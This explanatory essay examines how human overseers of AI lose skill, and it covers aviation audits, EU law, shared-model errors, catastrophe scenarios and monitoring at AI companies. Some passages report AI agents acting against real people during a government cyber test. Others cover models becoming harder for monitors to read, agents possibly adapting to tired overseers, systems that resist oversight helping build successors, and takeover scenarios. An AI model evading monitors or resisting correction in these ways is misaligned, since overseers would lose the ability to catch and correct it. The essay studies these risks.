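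A later audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), found that the FAA didn't know whether airlines had followed this advice. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure. Of the nine randomly chosen airlines the auditors visited, two had analysed how much their pilots used autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged manual flying limited it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew.

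Tests can also miss the problem if people are allowed to use the automation. One pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes while being graded. Pilots' own impressions are also a poor substitute for testing. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, the pilots' average scores with basic instruments ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs.

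In 2013 the FAA adopted a rule requiring more manual flying in simulator training, including manually flown arrivals and departures, but airlines didn't have to comply until 2019. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reported that the agency also repeated its advice about normal flights. The FAA then designed a 20-minute survey to ask airlines and other operators what they had done in response. The FAA's non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), said that every pilot should be fully capable of flying manually and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise.

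Airlines have good simulators, flight recorders and a regulator that licenses every pilot, but it was still hard to find out how much pilots practised. Most employers lack these advantages, so an ordinary company is unlikely to know how often its lawyers or programmers work without AI unless it keeps records.

### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 will require organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan point out that the law doesn't specify how to maintain that competence when AI does the routine work, or how to check that people could cope if part of the system became unavailable.

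These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. This group includes AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The new date covers both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.

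Organisations must already support AI literacy among staff who use AI, but a lawyer who understands how language models work may still be unable to recognise a bad indemnity clause.

The delay gives a European committee time to write technical standards, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. The committee could make competence measurable, for example by asking companies to test staff regularly without the AI. Otherwise, a company might satisfy an inspector with training certificates and job descriptions, which are weak evidence that anybody can still catch an error. The legal department's contract tool would probably not count as high-risk, so the department would have to set its own standard.

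### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to keep overseers alert and skilled. They did not test any of these, but other researchers have tested some.

Two remedies are to make people record their own view before they see the AI's answer, and to let them decide whether to see it at all. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested both in 2021, in an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. People were less likely to follow wrong advice with these designs than when they were only shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the most protective version.

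Recording a view first also uses some of the time that AI saves. If a lawyer took 20 minutes per contract, recording a view on all thousand contracts would take about 333 hours a year. Recording a view on a random 50 would take about 17 hours and still give the lawyer some practice.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between assisted and unassisted work. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues returned an automated monitoring task to the participants for ten minutes. Afterwards, the participants noticed more of the automation's failures. This is good evidence that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but the experiment was far too short to show whether such spells preserve skill over years.

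Practice on realistic exercises may do more to build skill. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education, which found that simulators combined with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. The evidence for training people to resist automation bias is weaker, since such training did not help Skitka's students notice events that the automation did not announce.

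Planted errors are also useful as warnings. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Airports already do something similar with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. Employers could also track whether people approve work faster without rejecting more of it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge performance. Staff might then learn to look careful, for instance by leaving a contract open on screen for longer.

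Two of the proposed checks are new and untested. One is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is whether an AI agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer gets tired, which could be a sign that the agent has adapted to weak oversight.

Some cheaper remedies need less evidence because they mainly remove obvious obstacles. An employer can stop rewarding lawyers for the number of contracts they approve, or ensure that whoever checks a deal doesn't earn a bonus when it goes through. These changes can't restore lost skills, but they make people more likely to use the skills they have.

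Combining several remedies makes sense because only some depend on the overseer's judgment at the time. A tired lawyer may answer a prompt such as "What would change your mind?" without thinking, but a scheduled break or an independent audit goes ahead however tired the lawyer is. No long trial has yet tested such a combination with people who supervise AI agents.

### When there are too few people to check the work

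An organisation can have excellent checkers but too few of them. The legal department handles about 20 contracts a week. If a careful reading without the tool takes two hours, a week's contracts take 40 hours, which fills one lawyer's working week and leaves no time for writing drafts. If AI drafting has doubled the number of contracts, one lawyer will fall 20 contracts further behind every week.

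Scientific conferences have had trouble expanding every part of their checking at the same pace. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewers write reports on each paper, and area chairs weigh those reports and help decide which to accept. Gan and Gan compiled figures from the conference's records.

| ICLR | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 7,262 | 11,603 | +60% |
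| Reviewers | 8,950 | 18,325 | +105% |
| Area chairs | 624 | 823 | +32% |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.6 | 14.1 | +21% |

ICLR had more reviewers per paper after it introduced a rule requiring authors to review. The rule didn't cover area chairs, who had to settle disagreements, and they became busier. At NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, the number of submissions per area chair also rose, from 11.2 to 13.0. These numbers don't show that AI caused the growth or that the quality of decisions fell.

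The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the 2027 conference requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. It also limits authors to five submissions and makes submissions public with their authors' names.

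The video moves some of the checking from reviewers to authors, who have to understand a paper well enough to explain it and may find mistakes as they prepare. It also makes it harder to submit a paper that no human understands. But an author can clearly explain a proof that is wrong, and reviewers need time to watch the videos. If a conference received a thousand ten-minute videos, watching each one once would take about 167 hours.

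AI can find security flaws in software faster than people can fix them. The people who maintain the software have to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

If a team can handle ten reports of flaws a week but receives fifteen, it will have 260 waiting after a year. More training might help it work a little faster, but the team mostly needs more maintainers, better tools for testing repairs, or a way to deal with the most dangerous flaws first.

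## Whether these failures could add up to a catastrophe

Lost skill, shared errors and missing checks do more damage together than separately, because each removes a limit on the harm from the others.

### A hundred firms and one bad week

Suppose 100 firms use AI for the same kind of work, and each has a 5% chance of a serious AI error in any week. If the errors are independent, about five firms have one in a typical week, and only about one week in 87 has more than ten. If the errors all come from one model that every firm uses, all 100 firms have one in the same week about once every twenty weeks, and none do in the other weeks. The average is the same in both cases, at five errors a week or 260 a year.

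Someone at each firm may still catch the error. The table uses catch rates of 75% and 21.5%, which come from Gan and Gan's simulation of organisations whose automated checker has just failed.

| Checking at each firm | Firms harmed in an average week | Firms harmed in the week of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two overseers who each catch 75% | 0.3 | 6 |
| One overseer who catches 75% | 1.3 | 25 |
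| One overseer who catches 21.5% | 3.9 | about 78 |

Removing the second overseer quadruples the harm, and letting the remaining overseer's skill fade roughly triples it again. Sharing a model concentrates a year's harm into two or three weeks.

That matters if customers of the harmed firms turn to the others for help. With 25 firms out of action, the other 75 would each have to take on a third more work, which they could probably manage for a week. With 78 out of action, the remaining 22 would each have to take on extra work equal to three and a half times their usual load.

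The example depends on several assumptions:

- *Sharing.* All 100 firms use exactly the same model and meet the error in the same week. Real firms use various models and versions, whose errors overlap only partly.
- *Detection.* Overseers catch errors independently of one another, including the two at the same firm. If people in general overlook this kind of error, it could harm all 100 firms.
- *No automated help.* The firms' checking tools are down or miss the error.
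- *Equal error rates.* The AI makes as many errors at firms with weak overseers as at firms with good ones. But in the simulation, the 21.5% belongs to the organisation with the best tool. If better AI made bad weeks less than a third as common, the firms would suffer less harm overall, though each bad week would be just as bad.
- *Equal harm.* Every uncaught error does the same damage, and no firm warns the others. In practice, the first firm to notice might alert the rest within hours.

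The worst week in the table is not a catastrophe if the only result is that 78 firms sign bad contracts. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples are extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Ordinary failures at work could lead to something like this only if the damage spread far beyond the firms and people could not repair it.

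### How small failures might accumulate

Most writing on existential risk from AI concerns a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions can start with ordinary faults, such as a bug in one model that makes other systems fail or corrupted data in a training pipeline that several models share.

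Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

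Lost skills and shared models could make this scenario worse. If the grids ran on similar software, one attack might work against all of them, and engineers who had never restarted a grid by hand would take longer to restore power. But most of the damage comes from attackers, propaganda, unemployment and war, which could all happen even with excellent human oversight.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered.

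Bales breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and together they will amount to a catastrophe. There is already evidence of several kinds of harm, and the 100-firm example shows how harms can interact. The third claim has the least support. Bales doesn't try to prove it and deliberately leaves out AI's benefits, aiming only to show that the danger is plausible enough to study.

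Bales also explains how AI could cause more accidental harm than the people it replaces, even if it makes fewer mistakes. This could happen if AI runs connected systems in which one failure brings down everything, whereas a person's mistake would have affected only one part.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI took over most of these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people want, even if every AI system did as its owner asked.

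Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. They also think trying to fix one problem could worsen another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money among people who no longer have jobs, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the mildest outcome, people remain rich but have little say in what happens. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or other basic needs.

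Two parts of the argument apply to partly automated work today. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to less careful competitors. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it. A law firm that did this would have too few people to check contracts if the better AI arrived later than expected.

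The central step, however, requires AI that can outcompete people at nearly all mental work. So far, AI assists with only a small share of American work hours, and the people it assists still earn wages and pay taxes. Lost skills could make it harder for people to take work back from AI, but they would not by themselves make governments and companies stop needing people.

### The "hot mess"

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines looking back on a disastrous decade. He considers familiar dangers, such as engineered viruses, AI takeover and dictatorship, but guesses that if AI turns out badly, no single event or cause will be to blame. He calls this the "hot mess" scenario and compares it with the First World War, which became a disaster on a scale none of the countries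 involved had intended.

In one of his examples, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Companies build fewer data centres, computing power becomes scarce, and the richest customers get most of it. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts new models, so only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best ones. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes its AI and robots have given it a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

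Failures in partly automated work could contribute to the early part of this story, since Barak says smaller AI accidents could help make people frightened and distrustful. The later steps are about how governments react. The table shows what some of the main steps in these arguments require.

| Step | Who describes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Employers stop teaching skills that they expect AI to replace | Kulveit and colleagues | Only a belief that better AI is coming |
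| One failure brings down many connected systems | Bales | AI that many important systems depend on |
| A cyberattack blacks out three continents | Kasirzadeh | Attackers with powerful AI, and poorly defended grids |
| A government panics after an attack and restricts AI | Barak | An attack, possibly with today's AI |
| A country thinks its AI gives it a chance to win a war | Barak | Far more capable AI and robots, or a mistaken belief in them |
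| Economies and governments no longer need people | Kulveit and colleagues | AI and robots that outcompete people at nearly everything |

Lost skill, shared errors and missing checks could contribute directly to the first two. They could also make an attack harder to stop or recover from. They don't explain why a country would start a war or why a government would no longer need its citizens.

### What critics of these stories say

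Some critics think the stories of catastrophe lack clear steps. A world with many capable AI systems could also be much better run than today's, so anyone predicting disaster should explain which step would lead to it and what people could measure to detect it in advance.

A detailed story is also less likely than it feels. Barak's example has about eight steps, and if each had a 50% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence would have a 0.4% chance. But Barak offers it as only one of many ways things could go wrong. He describes the hot mess as a catch-all category, which is one reason it can seem more likely than any specific danger. He still thinks AI will more likely than not turn out very well.

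Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes things worse. In their accounts, society moves towards disaster with little opposition, whereas real people form movements, change laws and refuse to use things. The criticism of their emphasis is reasonable, but slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries.

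Jedlička thinks people's expectations of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the AI exists, much as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Resistance could therefore slow a dangerous trend or start a new crisis, as in Barak's story.

### When small failures lead to repairs

Another objection, the adaptation view, is that institutions learn from small failures before they become large ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did this after AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its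 testing.

The institute could learn from this failure because it found out what the agents had done and had the power to stop the tests. Hospitals that used the biased health-risk program kept using it for years because their ordinary results didn't reveal the problem.

A simple calculation shows how much difference noticing makes. Suppose a hidden flaw causes ten minor failures for every disaster, in random order, and people repair it as soon as they notice a minor failure. If they notice a share q of the minor failures, the chance that a disaster comes first is

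1 ÷ (1 + 10q)

If people notice 90% of minor failures, as they might with outages, the chance is 10%. If they notice only 5%, as they might with missing liability caps, it is 67%.

Shared models also give people fewer chances to learn from errors. In the 100-firm example, if errors were independent, at least one firm would have an error to investigate almost every week. With a shared model, there would be a 26% chance that no firm had an error for six months, and managers might conclude that the AI was safe. When a shared error did occur, they would notice it if it was an outage, but they might miss a failure of judgement.

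People who notice a failure also need a way to get it fixed. A nurse who has seen a faulty alert can't change the software in other hospitals, and the supplier may never hear about it. Industries can partly solve this by collecting reports of minor failures in one place, as aviation does. Ten hospitals that each saw one odd result might then discover that they had the same problem.

### The strike on a school in Minab

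Partly automated target selection in war can already cause terrible harm. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American military used Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

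Accounts of the cause differ:

- *What officials have told the press.* Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- *What Palantir denies.* The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
- *What Anthropic's chief executive has said.* Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision.
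- *What remains unpublished.* The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

The officials' explanations point to different failures. If the intelligence was outdated, the software may have worked as intended but used wrong information about the target. If people relied too much on AI, they may have had the skill to notice the mistake but not looked closely enough. If somebody ignored a warning, a check caught the problem but the person with authority did not act on it. Better training in spotting errors would have helped with only some of these failures.

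Nobody outside the military can tell from the total of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours how much time anyone spent on the school. The total works out to about one target every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked at the same time, and they may have examined some targets weeks earlier. If 20 people had divided 1,000 targets evenly and worked for the full 24 hours, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

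Militaries have made similar mistakes without modern AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Officials blamed a flawed method of locating the intended target and databases that still listed the embassy at an old address. An intelligence officer had raised doubts before the attack. So outdated information and a warning that no one acts on can be enough to cause a disaster like the one in Minab.

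Judging AI's part in the strike would require investigators to publish whether the software proposed the school as a target, how old its information was, who reviewed it and what the warnings said. They would also have to say whether the military removed or shortened human checks when it adopted Maven. Until then, the strike is evidence of how severe the harm can be in work that people share with AI, but not of which part of that work failed.

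### People who check AI at AI companies

Weak checking could probably do the most harm at AI companies. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, but people still have to decide whether the next model is safe to train, use and release. Millions of people may then use that model, and the company may use it to build another.

The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) summarises the study in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR examined staff surveys and internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, progress without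 that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

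If AI produces code faster, human reviewers can fall behind, though faster research doesn't prove that anyone is checking less carefully. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a possible case of a late warning. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

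Developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected. Because these changes are in the AI, they would make oversight harder even if the people in charge lost none of their skill.

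The effect of weak checking could also grow over several generations of models. Suppose each new model has ten new hidden faults and inherits every fault developers missed in the previous one. If developers catch 75% of the faults each time, the number left after checking eventually settles at about 3. If they catch 21.5%, it settles at about 37. A drop in skill that roughly triples the faults missed in one model would therefore leave 11 times as many in the long run. The real difference could be smaller, because developers can retrain a model from scratch and many faults would not pass to the next one.

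EleutherAI, a research group, has built a more detailed model of a related danger, in which AI systems that resist oversight help to build successors that do the same. Under the model's central assumptions, such systems end up doing about a quarter of the AI work that goes into building new AI. That share could be below 10% if developers made half as many of these systems by accident, or if they were three to six times better at finding and correcting misbehaviour.

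These numbers are very uncertain. EleutherAI calibrated its model as if all misbehaviour reproduced itself in later systems, which it acknowledges is not true today. The model may be more useful for showing that developers can lose control gradually, rather than at one identifiable moment, as their ability to find misbehaviour falls behind. In the model, developers usually see more misbehaviour as things get worse, but every safe path has a dangerous one that looks almost the same.

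### Whether loss of control is the greater danger

Many people who worry about AI think lost skills and shared errors are minor compared with losing control of a system more capable than any human. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's findings as a sign that AI might be able to drive its own improvement within a year. He thinks this would probably kill everyone if it happened that quickly, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could slow.

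If he is right, a society would still be in great danger even if its contract lawyers were excellent. An AI takeover could happen without any of the failures in the 100-firm example, and could do far more harm. This is a good reason to put more effort into controlling advanced AI than into preserving most ordinary office skills. The case for neglecting the skills of people who check AI at AI companies is weaker, because they may have to notice that something is wrong.

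Barak is less worried about takeover. He argues that today's models usually fail by misunderstanding a task or going about it the wrong way, not by secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore have AI systems monitor one another without expecting them to conspire, and can add monitors to catch more failures. But monitors can miss the same failures without conspiring, as Kohli's nine AI judges did, so adding more may not help much.

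Gan and Gan note that maintaining human skill does not protect against errors beyond people's ability to evaluate. If a new model produces research that no human can judge, more practice in reading code won't solve the problem. Models' capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

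AI companies can at least find some of the problems they missed by running new tests on old models. EleutherAI found signs in Anthropic's published model reports that newer tests reveal more misbehaviour in the same model than older tests did. It recommends that companies keep their old models, tests and working conditions so they can regularly make such comparisons. If the tests kept improving but stopped finding much in old models, developers would have better grounds for thinking they had found most of the problems.
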